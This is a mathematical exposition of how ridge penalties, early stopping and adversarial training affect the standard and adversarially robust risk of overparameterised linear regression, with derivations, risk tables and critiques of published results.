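A ridge penalty shrinks the estimate most along directions in which the training inputs vary least, so its effect on the parallel and orthogonal errors depends on how the inputs' variance is spread over directions. Donhauser and colleagues calculate this effect with random matrix theory. Their formula gives the robust risk for every penalty, attack size and overparameterisation ratio, so it can be used to work out how much a penalty improves robustness and how much it increases standard risk.

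### The limiting risk of ridge regression

The theorem assumes standard normal inputs and a true parameter of length 1, and it allows random error of variance $\sigma^2$ in the training labels. Fix a penalty $\lambda > 0$ and let $n$ and $d$ grow with $d/n \to \gamma$. With probability 1, the robust risk under consistent perturbations then converges to

$$S + \epsilon^2 O + 2\epsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{S\,O},$$

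where $S$ and $O$ are now the limits of the standard risk and the orthogonal error:

$$S = \lambda^2 m'(-\lambda) + \sigma^2\gamma\big(m(-\lambda) - \lambda m'(-\lambda)\big), \qquad O = S - \lambda^2 m(-\lambda)^2 .$$

The function $m$ has an explicit formula, which at the point $-\lambda$ reads

$$m(-\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(1-\gamma+\lambda)^2+4\gamma\lambda}\;-\;(1-\gamma+\lambda)}{2\gamma\lambda},$$

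and $m'$ is the derivative of $m$ with respect to its argument. The first expression is the closed form for the robust risk of any linear model, so the new content is in $S$ and $O$. Both depend on the training inputs only through $m$.

### Sample eigenvalues and the function m

The true variance of the inputs is 1 in every direction. The variances in the training sample are the eigenvalues of $\hat\Sigma = X^\top X/n$, which would all approach 1 if $n$ grew while $d$ stayed fixed. When $d$ grows in proportion to $n$, they stay spread out, and the Marchenko–Pastur law describes their limiting distribution. For $\gamma > 1$, a fraction $1 - 1/\gamma$ of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, because $n$ examples cannot span $d$ dimensions. The rest lie between $(\sqrt\gamma-1)^2$ and $(\sqrt\gamma+1)^2$. At $\gamma = 2$, half of the eigenvalues are zero and the other half range from 0.17 to 5.83.

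The function $m$ is the Stieltjes transform of this law, so $m(z)$ is the average of $1/(s-z)$ over the eigenvalues $s$. We need this average because ridge regression misses a fraction $f = \lambda/(s+\lambda)$ of the true parameter along a direction where the training inputs have variance $s$. Since the inputs are isotropic, the eigenvectors of $\hat\Sigma$ have no preferred direction. In high dimensions $\theta^\star$ is therefore spread evenly over them, and we can compute the errors from simple averages of $f$ over the eigenvalues.

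The average of $f$ is $\lambda m(-\lambda) = 1 - a$, where $a = \langle\hat\theta_\lambda,\theta^\star\rangle$ is the overlap of the estimate with the true parameter. The parallel error is therefore $(1-a)^2$. Without label noise, the standard risk is the average of $f^2$, which is $\lambda^2m'(-\lambda)$. The orthogonal error is the standard risk minus the parallel error. This is the average of $f^2$ minus the square of the average of $f$, which is the variance of $f$ across directions.

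For the interpolator, $f$ is 0 in the directions that the data cover and 1 in the others, which is as uneven as it can be. Increasing the penalty raises $f$ towards 1 in the covered directions but cannot lower it in the uncovered ones, so it evens out the errors only by increasing them in the covered directions.

### How the proof finds the two errors

The closed form reduces the problem to finding the limits of $S$ and $O$. For $S$, Donhauser and colleagues start from a theorem by Hastie and colleagues that gives the limit of the standard risk averaged over the label noise. They need the limit for a single draw of the noise, so they split the squared error into a part from the true parameter, a part from the noise and a cross term. The first two parts converge to the two terms in the formula for $S$, and the cross term vanishes. This step relies on the nonzero eigenvalues staying between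 fixed positive bounds when $\gamma \neq 1$.

For $O$, they use Pythagoras' theorem in the form

$$O = \|\theta^\star-\hat\theta_\lambda\|_2^2 - \langle\theta^\star-\hat\theta_\lambda,\theta^\star\rangle^2 .$$

The inner product equals $\lambda\langle(\lambda I+\hat\Sigma)^{-1}\theta^\star,\theta^\star\rangle$ apart from a noise term that vanishes. Hastie and colleagues had already shown that this quantity converges to $\lambda m(-\lambda)$.

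The last step extends the result to the minimum-norm interpolator by letting $\lambda$ go to zero. For $\gamma > 1$ this requires the limit

$$\lambda m(-\lambda) \to 1 - \frac{1}{\gamma},$$

which follows from the meaning of $m$. The zero eigenvalues each contribute 1 to the average of $f$, and the contributions of the others vanish with $\lambda$. The interpolator's overlap is then $1/\gamma$, in agreement with the direct calculation from the projection.

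The appendix to the paper has a misprint at this point. It gives $1/(\gamma(\gamma-1))$ as the limit of $m$ itself, but $m(-\lambda)$ has no finite limit when $\gamma > 1$. The expansion in Hastie and colleagues is

$$m(-\lambda) = \frac{\gamma-1}{\gamma\lambda} + \frac{1}{\gamma(\gamma-1)} + \dots,$$

where the remaining terms vanish with $\lambda$. The appendix has kept the second term and dropped the first. Taken literally, the printed limit would send $\lambda m(-\lambda)$ to zero and make all of the interpolator's error orthogonal. At $\gamma = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.4$ its robust risk would come out at 0.90 instead of 0.77. The theorem itself is unaffected, because it is stated in terms of $m$.

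### A simpler form without noise

The formula for $m$ makes it hard to see how the risk depends on the penalty $\lambda$. When the labels are noiseless, the analysis is simpler if we use the overlap $a$ as the variable instead of $\lambda$.

The Stieltjes transform satisfies a quadratic equation, which for $z = -\lambda$ is $m\,(1-\gamma+\gamma\lambda m+\lambda) = 1$. Substituting $\lambda m = 1-a$ and rearranging gives

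$$\lambda = \frac{(1-a)(1-\gamma a)}{a} .$$

The overlap is $1/\gamma$ when $\lambda = 0$ and falls steadily to 0 as the penalty grows.

To find $S$, note that the derivative of $f = \lambda/(s+\lambda)$ with respect to $\lambda$ satisfies $\lambda f' = f - f^2$. Averaging this over the eigenvalues gives $S = (1-a) + \lambda\,\frac{da}{d\lambda}$. The equation for $\lambda$ gives $\frac{da}{d\lambda} = -\frac{a^2}{1-\gamma a^2}$, and inserting this leads to

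$$S = \frac{(1-a)^2}{1-\gamma a^2}, \qquad O = S - (1-a)^2 = \gamma a^2 S .$$

The robust risk is therefore the standard risk multiplied by a factor for the attack:

$$R_\epsilon = S\,\Big(1 + 2\epsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2\gamma}{\pi}}\;a + \epsilon^2\gamma a^2\Big).$$

For example, when $\gamma = 4$ and $\lambda = 3.5$, $a$ is exactly $1/8$. The standard risk is $49/60$, or 0.817, and the orthogonal error is one sixteenth of that. At $\epsilon = 0.4$, the attack multiplies the standard risk by 1.17, giving a robust risk of 0.955.

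### No penalty is best for standard risk and never for robust risk

The derivative of the standard risk with respect to the overlap is

$$\frac{dS}{da} = \frac{2(\gamma a-1)}{(1-a)(1-\gamma a^2)}\,S .$$

It is negative for every $a$ below $1/\gamma$ and zero at $a = 1/\gamma$. Increasing the penalty lowers $a$, so the formula agrees with the earlier result that $\lambda = 0$ is best for standard risk.

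The attack factor, on the other hand, increases with $a$ at every point, including $a = 1/\gamma$. A small penalty thus has the same first-order advantage as a small rescaling. The slope of the robust risk at $\lambda = 0$ is

$$\frac{dR_\epsilon}{d\lambda}\bigg|_{\lambda=0} = -\frac{2\epsilon}{\gamma^2}\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{2\gamma}{\pi}}+\epsilon\right),$$

which is negative for every $\epsilon > 0$ and every $\gamma > 1$. In this model, then, some positive penalty beats exact fitting however weak the attack is. At $\gamma = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.4$ the slope is about $-0.31$. A penalty of 0.01 lowers the robust risk by about 0.003 and raises the standard risk by only 0.0001.

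The penalty helps only because the attack gives orthogonal error more weight, and no minimum attack strength is needed. The squared parallel and orthogonal errors sum to the standard risk, and every penalty raises that sum, so the squared parallel error must rise by more than the squared orthogonal error falls. Donhauser and colleagues instead observe that the orthogonal error falls faster than the parallel error rises, and conclude that some positive penalty helps if the attack is strong enough. Their observation holds near $\lambda = 0$ for the lengths of the errors when $\gamma$ exceeds 2, but not for the squared errors, which enter the risk.

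### What the best penalty gains

The table gives the risks at $\epsilon = 0.4$, calculated from these formulas. "Best" marks the penalty with the lowest robust risk.

| $\gamma$ | $\lambda$ | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.340 |
| 1.25 | 0.004 (best) | 0.201 | 0.339 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.766 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.503 | 0.752 |
| 2 | 0.20 (best) | 0.518 | 0.746 |
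| 3 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.948 |
| 3 | 1.3 (best) | 0.714 | 0.901 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.750 | 1.019 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.766 | 0.971 |
| 4 | 3.6 (best) | 0.818 | 0.955 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.875 | 1.090 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.891 | 1.029 |
| 8 | 59 (best) | 0.973 | 0.999 |

The best penalty increases very quickly with the overparameterisation ratio $\gamma$. On a workshop poster, Donhauser and colleagues plot the robust risk against $1/\lambda$ for ratios of 2, 2.8 and 4.5. According to the formulas, the curves reach their minima at penalties of about 0.20, 0.97 and 5.4. Part of this increase occurs because the nonzero eigenvalues also grow with $\gamma$, and a given penalty shrinks the estimate less in directions with large eigenvalues. But at $\gamma = 8$ the best penalty is far larger than even the largest eigenvalue, 14.7, and the ridge estimate keeps between 5% and 20% of the interpolator's component in each direction with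 a nonzero eigenvalue.

How much the ridge penalty raises standard risk depends on how much robustness it adds. At $\gamma = 2$, a penalty of 0.07 achieves about 70% of the available robustness gain with a fifth of the increase in standard risk that the full gain requires. At $\gamma = 4$, a penalty of 1 achieves three quarters of the gain with about a quarter of the increase. At every ratio, the first part of the gain raises standard risk only slightly because the standard risk is flat near the interpolator.

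At $\gamma = 4$, the penalty that minimises the robust risk lowers it by 6% but raises the standard risk by 9%. At $\gamma = 2$, it lowers the robust risk by 2.6% and raises the standard risk by 3.5%. A smaller penalty is therefore better for a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. The best penalty for any such mixture is still positive, but at $\gamma = 2$ with only one input in ten attacked, it lowers the average risk by less than 0.1%.

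Ridge regression is also an inefficient way to shrink the interpolator when $\gamma$ is close to 1. At $\gamma = 1.25$, the best rescaling of the interpolator lowers the robust risk by about 2%, while the best ridge penalty lowers it by only 0.3%. The smallest nonzero eigenvalues of the sample covariance are near 0.014 and the largest are near 4.5. Even a penalty of 0.004 therefore shrinks the estimate by more than a fifth in the lowest-variance directions and hardly at all in the highest-variance ones, which turns it away from the best direction. As a result, increasing the penalty starts to raise the robust risk before it has shortened the estimate much.

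For weak attacks, expanding the formulas in small $\epsilon$ gives a gain of roughly $\frac{2}{\pi}\epsilon^2(1-1/\gamma)^2$ for the best rescaling and $\frac{2}{\pi}\epsilon^2(1-1/\gamma)^3$ for the best ridge penalty. Ridge regression thus achieves a fraction $1-1/\gamma$ of the gain from rescaling, which is a fifth at $\gamma = 1.25$, half at $\gamma = 2$ and seven eighths at $\gamma = 8$.

### Comparison with predicting zero

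Predicting zero has risk 1 with or without an attack. Hastie and colleagues call this the null risk and mark it in their plots. With noiseless labels, the interpolator's standard risk, $1-1/\gamma$, is always below it. Under attack, the interpolator's risk is not always below this baseline, which affects how to interpret the gains from ridge at high ratios. Donhauser and colleagues compare ridge regression with the interpolator, not with the null risk.

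At $\epsilon = 0.4$, the interpolator's robust risk rises above 1 at a ratio of about $\gamma = 3.6$. It peaks at 1.098 near $\gamma = 12.6$, then slowly returns towards 1 because the interpolator approaches zero as the ratio grows. Above $\gamma \approx 3.6$, always predicting zero gives a lower robust risk than the interpolator.

The best ridge solution does better than predicting zero only up to a point. For a very large penalty, $a$ is close to 0, the standard risk is approximately $1 - 2a$ and the attack factor is approximately $1 + 2\epsilon\sqrt{2\gamma/\pi}\,a$. A small nonzero estimate therefore improves on zero only if

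$$\epsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2\gamma}{\pi}} < 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \gamma < \frac{\pi}{2\epsilon^2} .$$

For $\epsilon = 0.4$, this threshold is 9.8. Above the threshold, the robust risk falls towards 1 as the penalty grows but never goes below 1, so the best penalty is infinite. The corresponding threshold for rescaling the interpolator is exactly 1 higher. Under a very large penalty, the ridge estimate points along $\hat\Sigma\theta^\star$, a slightly worse direction than the interpolator's.

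At $\gamma = 8$ the best ridge penalty, like the best rescaling, lowers the robust risk mainly by shrinking the predictions towards zero. The robust risk falls by 8%, from 1.090 to 0.999, but predicting zero already gives 1. Predicting zero also has a standard risk of 1. The interpolator's standard risk is 0.125 lower than that, while the best ridge solution's is only 0.027 lower. The absolute reduction in robust risk relative to the interpolator is largest near $\gamma = 12.6$, where the best ridge solution is the zero vector.

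The more convincing cases are at moderate ratios. At $\gamma = 3$, the best ridge solution has a robust risk of 0.901, 5% lower than the interpolator's and 10% lower than that of predicting zero. It also keeps most of the interpolator's advantage on ordinary inputs, with a standard risk of 0.714 compared with the interpolator's 0.667.

A weaker attack moves these thresholds to higher ratios. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the best ridge solution beats the zero predictor up to $\gamma = 39$. At $\gamma = 8$, the interpolator's robust risk is 0.978, and a penalty of about 4.8 lowers it to 0.958 while raising the standard risk from 0.875 to 0.895. The resulting robust risk is lower than that of both the zero predictor and the interpolator, but only 2% lower than the interpolator's.

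### Simulations with and without label noise

The simulations with 1,000 training examples cover a range of dimensions, and their results lie close to the limiting curves. Donhauser and colleagues trained the linear models with 2,000 steps of gradient descent from zero and evaluated them at $\epsilon = 0.4$. The regularised model has a lower robust risk than the interpolator both with noiseless labels and with label noise of variance 0.2, even when $d$ is several times $n$. The code is public, and each run takes seconds to minutes on an ordinary processor.

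They calculated the trained models' risks from the closed form, using the known true parameter, and did not search for attacks on individual test inputs. The simulations are therefore evidence that the limits of $S$ and $O$ are accurate for 1,000 examples, but they don't test the closed form itself. That formula is exact for Gaussian inputs and linear models, so it doesn't need to be checked by simulation.

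The noisy experiments allow one to ask how much of the usual benefit of regularisation survives when the noise is gone. In terms of the overlap, label noise adds

$$\frac{\sigma^2\gamma a^2}{1-\gamma a^2}$$

to the standard risk. All of it is orthogonal error, because the noise has no systematic direction and its component along any single direction vanishes in high dimensions. The attacker can thus exploit the whole of the error from fitting noise. Minimising the robust risk with this term included gives the following values at $\epsilon = 0.4$:

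| $\gamma$ | Interpolator, $\sigma^2 = 0.2$ | Best ridge, $\sigma^2 = 0.2$ | Gain, $\sigma^2 = 0.2$ | Gain, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.130 | 0.861 | 0.269 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 1.148 | 0.977 | 0.171 | 0.064 |
| 8 | 1.151 | 1.000 | 0.151 | 0.091 |

At $\gamma = 2$ the penalty helps mostly by suppressing noise, since the gain without noise is less than a tenth of the gain with it. The penalty also lowers the standard risk at this ratio, from 0.70 to 0.66. At $\gamma = 8$ the gain without noise is about 60% of the gain with it. These figures support Donhauser and colleagues' claim that regularisation reduces a part of the robust risk unrelated to noise. But this part makes up a large share of the gain only at ratios where the best ridge solution hardly improves on predicting zero.

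### Choosing the penalty without knowing the truth

In the simulations, Donhauser and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by minimising the population risk, which requires knowing the true parameter. This is a fair way to show what the best penalty could achieve, but it is impossible with real data. In a footnote, they recommend standard tools such as cross-validation for practical use and cite theoretical guarantees for them.

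Ordinary cross-validation would not find the right penalty for robust risk. The leave-one-out version fits the model to all but one training example, measures the error on the omitted example, and repeats this for every example. Hastie and colleagues prove that for isotropic inputs and a randomly drawn true parameter, the average of these errors converges to the standard risk plus the noise variance. Choosing $\lambda$ this way is therefore asymptotically as good as knowing the best penalty for standard risk. Without noise that penalty is zero, so the procedure would choose the smallest penalty available, which gives a fit close to the interpolator that the user is trying to avoid. Generalised cross-validation, which is easier to calculate, has the same limit in their theorem. *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (2026) studies this variant for misspecified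 linear models, but consistency for ordinary prediction error does not help a user who needs a low robust risk.

Choosing $\lambda$ to minimise the error on attacked held-out examples instead leads to too much shrinkage. A consistent perturbation must be orthogonal to $\theta^\star$, which the learner doesn't know, and without that restriction the validation error also penalises weight on the true direction. At $\gamma = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.4$, the limiting formulas give $\lambda \approx 0.54$ instead of 0.20. The consistent robust risk is then 0.758, so this procedure achieves only about 40% of the possible gain over the interpolator, and the standard risk rises to 0.558.

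If the theorem's assumptions hold and the labels have no noise, the best penalty, like the best rescaling, depends only on $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$, so the learner can use the formula. The length of the true parameter multiplies every risk by the same number, so it does not affect the choice. A learner with 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples who expects attacks of size 0.4 would set $\lambda$ to 0.20 without looking at the labels. The learner must measure the attack size in the units of the standardised inputs. With noisy labels, the learner would also need an estimate of the noise variance relative to the squared length of $\theta^\star$.

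The need to know $\epsilon$ is specific to an adversary who responds to the model. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) studies test inputs whose covariance differs from that of the training inputs. If the true parameter is random with no preferred direction, the best penalty is the same whatever the test covariance, so a user can tune it as if the covariance had not changed. Such a shift is fixed before training and has no particular relation to the fitted model's errors, whereas an attacker targets those errors, so the best penalty depends on the size of the attack. If the true parameter is fixed, a covariance shift can also change the best penalty, and the paper gives an overparameterised example with isotropic training inputs in which the best penalty is negative.

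## Early stopping and adversarial training as other ways to shrink the estimate

Few people who train large models set a ridge penalty by formula; more often they stop training early or train on inputs altered by an attacker. In noiseless linear regression, stopping early always gives an estimate that is more robust to attack than the interpolator, though usually less robust than a ridge estimate. Adversarial training with the squared loss often makes no difference, because its solution can be the interpolator.

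### The path from zero to the interpolator

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and $k$ steps of a small size $h$ correspond to time $t = kh$. On half the mean squared training error with noiseless labels, the flow moves the estimate at the rate $\hat\Sigma(\theta^\star - \theta)$, where $\hat\Sigma = X^\top X/n$ is the sample covariance. Starting from zero, it follows the path

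$$\theta(t) = \big(I - e^{-t\hat\Sigma}\big)\,\theta^\star .$$

At time $t$, the estimate has recovered a fraction $1 - e^{-ts}$ of the true parameter along an eigenvector of $\hat\Sigma$ with eigenvalue $s$. At $\gamma = 2$, the flow has recovered 99.7% of the true parameter along the highest-variance direction by time 1, but only 16% along the lowest-variance direction that the data cover.

In the two-dimensional example, the only positive eigenvalue is 2. The flow follows the path $(1-e^{-2t})\,(0.5, 0.5)$, so stopping early rescales the interpolator. The best scale at $\epsilon = 0.4$ was about 0.75, which the flow reaches at time 0.69.

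### Why stopping beats convergence

With many different eigenvalues the path bends, but a short argument still shows that some finite stopping time beats convergence. Let $c_i$ be the squared component of $\theta^\star$ along the $i$-th eigenvector and $s_i$ its eigenvalue. The overlap $a(t) = \langle\theta(t),\theta^\star\rangle$ rises towards $q$, the squared length of the interpolator. Two sums over the positive eigenvalues describe how far the flow still has to go:

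$$\eta(t) = \sum_{s_i>0} c_i e^{-ts_i}, \qquad \xi(t) = \sum_{s_i>0} c_i e^{-2ts_i} .$$

The overlap is $q - \eta$, and the two errors that enter the robust risk are

$$S(t) = (1-q) + \xi, \qquad O(t) = q(1-q) - 2(1-q)\,\eta - \eta^2 + \xi .$$

Let $s$ be the smallest positive eigenvalue. Each term of $\xi$ equals the matching term of $\eta$ times $e^{-ts_i}$, so $\xi \le e^{-ts}\eta$. Late in training, the standard risk therefore exceeds its final value by an amount that shrinks like $e^{-2ts}$. The orthogonal error is below its final value by about $2(1-q)\eta$, which shrinks only like $e^{-ts}$. Near the end, the standard risk barely falls while the orthogonal error is still growing.

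The robust risk increases smoothly with both $S$ and $O$. Once $t$ is large enough, the stopped model's lower orthogonal error outweighs its higher standard risk, so its robust risk is lower than the interpolator's. This holds for every attack size $\epsilon > 0$ and every training set with $q$ strictly between 0 and 1, without taking a high-dimensional limit.

Donhauser and colleagues treat early stopping as a consequence of their ridge theorem, reasoning that ridge solutions correspond to early-stopped ones. They leave a formal proof to future work, and the known correspondence is too loose to provide one.

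The standard risk falls throughout training, since $dS/dt = -2\sum c_i s_i e^{-2ts_i}$ is negative, and so does the training error. Apart from sampling error, the error on ordinary held-out inputs also keeps falling, so a user who relies on it to decide when to stop will train until the robust risk has risen back to the interpolator's.

### How closely time matches a penalty

To compare stopping at time $t$ with its ridge partner, the penalty $\lambda = 1/t$, Ali and colleagues use two inequalities, where $x$ stands for $ts$:

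$$e^{-x} \le \frac{1}{1+x}, \qquad 1-e^{-x} \le 1.2985\,\frac{x}{1+x} .$$

In every direction, the stopped estimate therefore keeps at least as much of the interpolator as the paired ridge estimate, and at most 1.2985 times as much. Squaring 1.2985 gives the bound on error. The stopped model's squared distance from the truth is at most 1.6862 times that of the paired ridge model, at every time and for any true parameter, with or without label noise. The factor comes entirely from the noise. With noiseless labels, the stopped model is never farther from the truth than the paired ridge model, because it keeps at least as much of the interpolator in every direction.

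When inputs are correlated, squared distance differs from error on new inputs. The proof then covers error on new inputs only on average over true parameter vectors drawn with no preferred direction, and Ali and colleagues do not know whether the bound holds for every fixed vector. In a simulation with 500 noisy examples and 1,000 dimensions, the two methods were much closer than the bound requires. The largest ratio of their risks along the path was 1.22, and their minimum risks differed by 0.4%.

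None of this shows that early stopping improves the robust risk, because the guarantee applies to risk without an attacker, and a factor of 1.69 is too loose to prove an improvement of a few per cent.

Ali and colleagues also show that the flow at time $t$ solves a ridge problem whose penalty differs by direction, with the value

$$\lambda_t(s) = \frac{s}{e^{ts}-1}$$

along a direction of variance $s$. For small $ts$ this is close to $1/t$, but for large $ts$ it is practically zero. At time 4.2, a direction with variance 0.17 has a penalty of 0.16, while a direction with variance 3 has a penalty of 0.00001.

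The difference matters for robustness. In high dimensions the orthogonal error is the variance, across directions, of the fraction of $\theta^\star$ that the estimate misses, so uneven shrinkage is a poor way to reduce it. Replacing the ridge fraction $\lambda/(s+\lambda)$ by $e^{-ts}$ and averaging numerically over the Marchenko–Pastur law gives these robust risks at $\epsilon = 0.4$:

| $\gamma$ | Interpolator | Best stopping time | Best ridge penalty | Best rescaling |
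|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.766 | 0.761 ($t = 4.2$) | 0.746 ($\lambda = 0.20$) | 0.728 |
| 3 | 0.948 | 0.918 ($t = 0.40$) | 0.901 ($\lambda = 1.3$) | 0.886 |
| 4 | 1.019 | 0.962 ($t = 0.16$) | 0.955 ($\lambda = 3.6$) | 0.944 |

At $\gamma = 2$, early stopping achieves only about a quarter of the gain from the best ridge penalty and lowers the robust risk by just 0.6%. At $\gamma = 4$, where the positive eigenvalues are less spread out relative to their size, it achieves almost 90% of that gain. The rule $\lambda = 1/t$ is only a rough guide to the best setting. At $\gamma = 4$, the best stopping time corresponds to a penalty of 6.3, while the best ridge penalty is 3.6. The stopped model's standard risk is 0.833, compared with 0.818 for ridge.

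Early stopping does worse relative to ridge when attacks are weak. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, ridge keeps a fixed fraction, $1-1/\gamma$, of the gain from rescaling. The best stopping time goes to infinity, where the flow is still shrinking only the few lowest-variance directions, and early stopping's share of the gain tends to zero in the high-dimensional limit. The theorem holds for every attack size, but the benefit it describes is too small to notice when attacks are weak.

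Early stopping and ridge regression can also perform differently without an attack. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, cite recent comparisons in which the best stopped model and the best ridge model have different risks. They also study kernel classifiers trained on partly random labels and find a case where standard error is lowest at interpolation, so label noise alone is not enough to make stopping worthwhile. In the noiseless regression problem, stopping helps because of the attack.

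### Stopping with unlimited data

Scetbon and Dohmatob also study the robustness of gradient descent along its whole path and reach similar-sounding conclusions, but in a different setting. Their learner has unlimited data, so the path is $(I-e^{-t\Sigma})\theta^\star$, with the true covariance $\Sigma$ in place of the sample covariance, and it ends at the true parameter $\theta^\star$. Their attacker may change the correct label.

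For Euclidean attacks, Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that gradient descent stopped at the best time has a risk within a factor of 1.6862 of the lowest any linear model can reach. The proof uses Xing and colleagues' result that the best model is the true parameter for weak attacks, zero for strong ones, and a ridge solution with some penalty $\beta$ in between. Gradient descent passes through both zero and the true parameter. For attacks in the middle range, they stop at time $1/\beta$ and use inequalities from Ali and colleagues to show that the stopped model's risk under an attack of size $r$ is at most the ridge model's risk under an attack of size $1.2985\,r$. Enlarging an attack by some factor raises the risk by at most the square of that factor, so the stopped model's risk is at most $1.2985^2 \approx 1.686$ times the ridge model's risk under the original attack.

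For isotropic inputs, the result is exact. The early-stopping path is the straight line $(1-e^{-t})\theta^\star$, ridge regression follows the same line, and the best model lies on it.

This does not explain why interpolation harms robustness in the noiseless problem. With unlimited isotropic data, early stopping helps only above an attack size of about 0.8, where the inconsistent risk favours short vectors. With the same data but consistent perturbations, the endpoint of the gradient descent path has zero robust risk, so stopping early could only increase it. With fewer examples than dimensions, gradient descent ends at a vector with orthogonal error, so stopping early helps against consistent attacks of any size.

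Their negative results carry over more readily, since they concern the shape of the path. Take two independent inputs of variance 1, a true parameter $(1/\sqrt m,\, 1)$, and an attacker who can move the first input by up to $r\sqrt m$ but the second by only $r/\sqrt m$. The allowed perturbations satisfy $\delta_1^2/m + m\,\delta_2^2 \le r^2$. For large $m$, the first input contributes little to the label and is very easy to attack, so it is sensible to ignore it and use the weights $(0, 1)$. Gradient descent can't reach those weights, because with isotropic inputs it only rescales the true parameter.

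For $m = 100$ and $r = 1$, the model $(0,1)$ has a risk of 0.036, while the best point on the path has a risk of 0.91. As $m$ grows, the first risk goes to zero and the second does not, so their ratio is unbounded. Scetbon and Dohmatob prove a similar result for attacks that cap the change to each coordinate, the kind most image experiments use. For some true parameters in high dimensions, every stopping time gives an arbitrarily bad model even though a robust one exists. In the elliptical case, rescaling the inputs to suit the attack before running gradient descent brings the risk within the same factor of 1.6862 of the optimum.

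They also give an example where gradient descent does better than plain rescaling. When the variances of the inputs fall off as a power of their rank, a stopped gradient descent run is near-optimal against certain Euclidean attacks, but no rescaled copy of the true parameter is. The advantage of rescaling in the table above therefore depends on isotropic inputs.

### Adversarial training with the squared loss

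Adversarial training replaces each training input by its worst perturbed version and minimises the resulting loss. If the perturbation is limited only in size, the squared loss has the same closed form as before, with the training residuals $r_i = y_i - \langle\theta,x_i\rangle$ in place of the test residual:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_2\big)^2 = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i^2 + \epsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2 + \frac{2\epsilon\|\theta\|_2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n|r_i| .$$

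The middle term is a ridge penalty with $\lambda = \epsilon^2$. The total cannot reach zero unless all the labels are zero, because a zero weight vector leaves residuals and any other weight vector makes the penalty positive. Donhauser and colleagues infer that adversarial training prevents interpolation and acts much like ridge regularisation, so they analyse only models trained on unperturbed inputs.

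The inference fails for small $\epsilon$, because an objective that stays above zero can still have its minimum at an exact fit. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023), Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm interpolator minimises this objective if and only if $\epsilon$ is at or below a threshold, which they compute from the training data. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) had already reported the threshold in experiments and given a sufficient condition for it.

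The last term of the objective keeps the solution at an exact fit when the attack is weak. It contains an absolute value, which has a kink at zero, so moving away from an exact fit immediately raises the objective in proportion to $\epsilon$. Shortening the weights lowers the objective only in proportion to $\epsilon^2$, which is too little to compensate when $\epsilon$ is small. Ridge regression has no such term, and its squared residuals are flat at zero, so even a tiny penalty moves the solution off the exact fit.

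In the two-dimensional example, which has one training example, the adversarial training loss of the model $c\,(0.5,0.5)$, with $c$ between 0 and 1, is the square of $(1-c) + 0.71\,\epsilon c$. The expression being squared is linear in $c$, so the minimum is at $c = 0$ or $c = 1$. It is at $c = 1$, the interpolator, when $\epsilon$ is below $\sqrt2$, and at $c = 0$ when $\epsilon$ is above $\sqrt2$. Training against attacks of size 0.4 therefore gives the interpolator, although the best scale for the consistent robust risk is 0.75.

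For many examples, Ribeiro and colleagues look at the slopes of the objective at the interpolator. Each zero residual can contribute any slope between $-1$ and $1$. The interpolator is optimal if some choice of these slopes cancels the pull of the penalty towards shorter weights, which in the Euclidean case requires

$$\epsilon \;\le\; \frac{\|\hat\theta_0\|_2}{n\,\max_i|\alpha_i|}, \qquad \alpha = (XX^\top)^{-1}y ,$$

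where $\hat\theta_0$ is the minimum-norm interpolator. For noiseless labels and isotropic Gaussian inputs one can work out the typical size of this threshold. The vector $\alpha$ points in a uniformly random direction, and its squared length is close to $1/(n\gamma(\gamma-1))$. The threshold is then about $\sqrt{\gamma-1}/M$, where $M$ is the largest absolute value among $n$ standard normal draws, typically 3.4 for 1,000 examples. That gives 0.29 at $\gamma = 2$, 0.51 at $\gamma = 4$ and 0.78 at $\gamma = 8$.

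A learner with 1,000 examples who trains against attacks of size 0.4 thus ends up with the interpolator at every ratio above about 2.8. The best ridge penalty grows quickly in the same range, so adversarial training at the test radius stops regularising just where more regularisation would help. The threshold falls as $n$ grows, but only as $1/\sqrt{\log n}$.

Ribeiro and colleagues consider the rising threshold favorable to the interpolator, because the interpolator then solves adversarial training for a larger radius. They support this with a bound on the gap between the square roots of the attacked and unattacked test errors. For an exact fit, the bound reduces to the test radius times the length of the estimate. It falls with $\gamma$ because the interpolator gets shorter, but it does not constrain the unattacked error, which rises with $\gamma$ in the noiseless isotropic problem. The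 interpolator's consistent robust risk at $\epsilon = 0.4$ still rises between $\gamma = 2$ and $\gamma = 8$.

Above the threshold, adversarial training no longer fits the data exactly and resembles ridge regression, until its estimate reaches zero at a second threshold. For noiseless isotropic inputs, this second threshold is close to $\sqrt{\pi(1+\gamma)/2}$, or 2.8 at $\gamma = 4$. A user could therefore regularise by training against stronger attacks than those expected at test time. In their experiments, the best training radius sometimes differed from the test radius.

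With a finite training set, the objective has a kink at every exact fit, including the interpolator. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) studies adversarial least squares when stochastic gradient descent sees each example only once. When labels are noiseless, the objective averaged over fresh examples has only one exact fit, the true parameter, so the kink is there. Sabelli shows that, up to constant factors, the risk evolves as it would under ordinary least squares with a ridge penalty and a learning rate that both change during training. If training converges, the final estimate is a ridge solution.

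Training with consistent perturbations would avoid all these difficulties, but only because the perturbations reveal $\theta^\star$. They must be orthogonal to $\theta^\star$, so the attacker has to know its direction. With noiseless labels, the training objective is then zero only at $\theta^\star$, so minimizing it recovers $\theta^\star$ exactly.

### Evidence from neural networks

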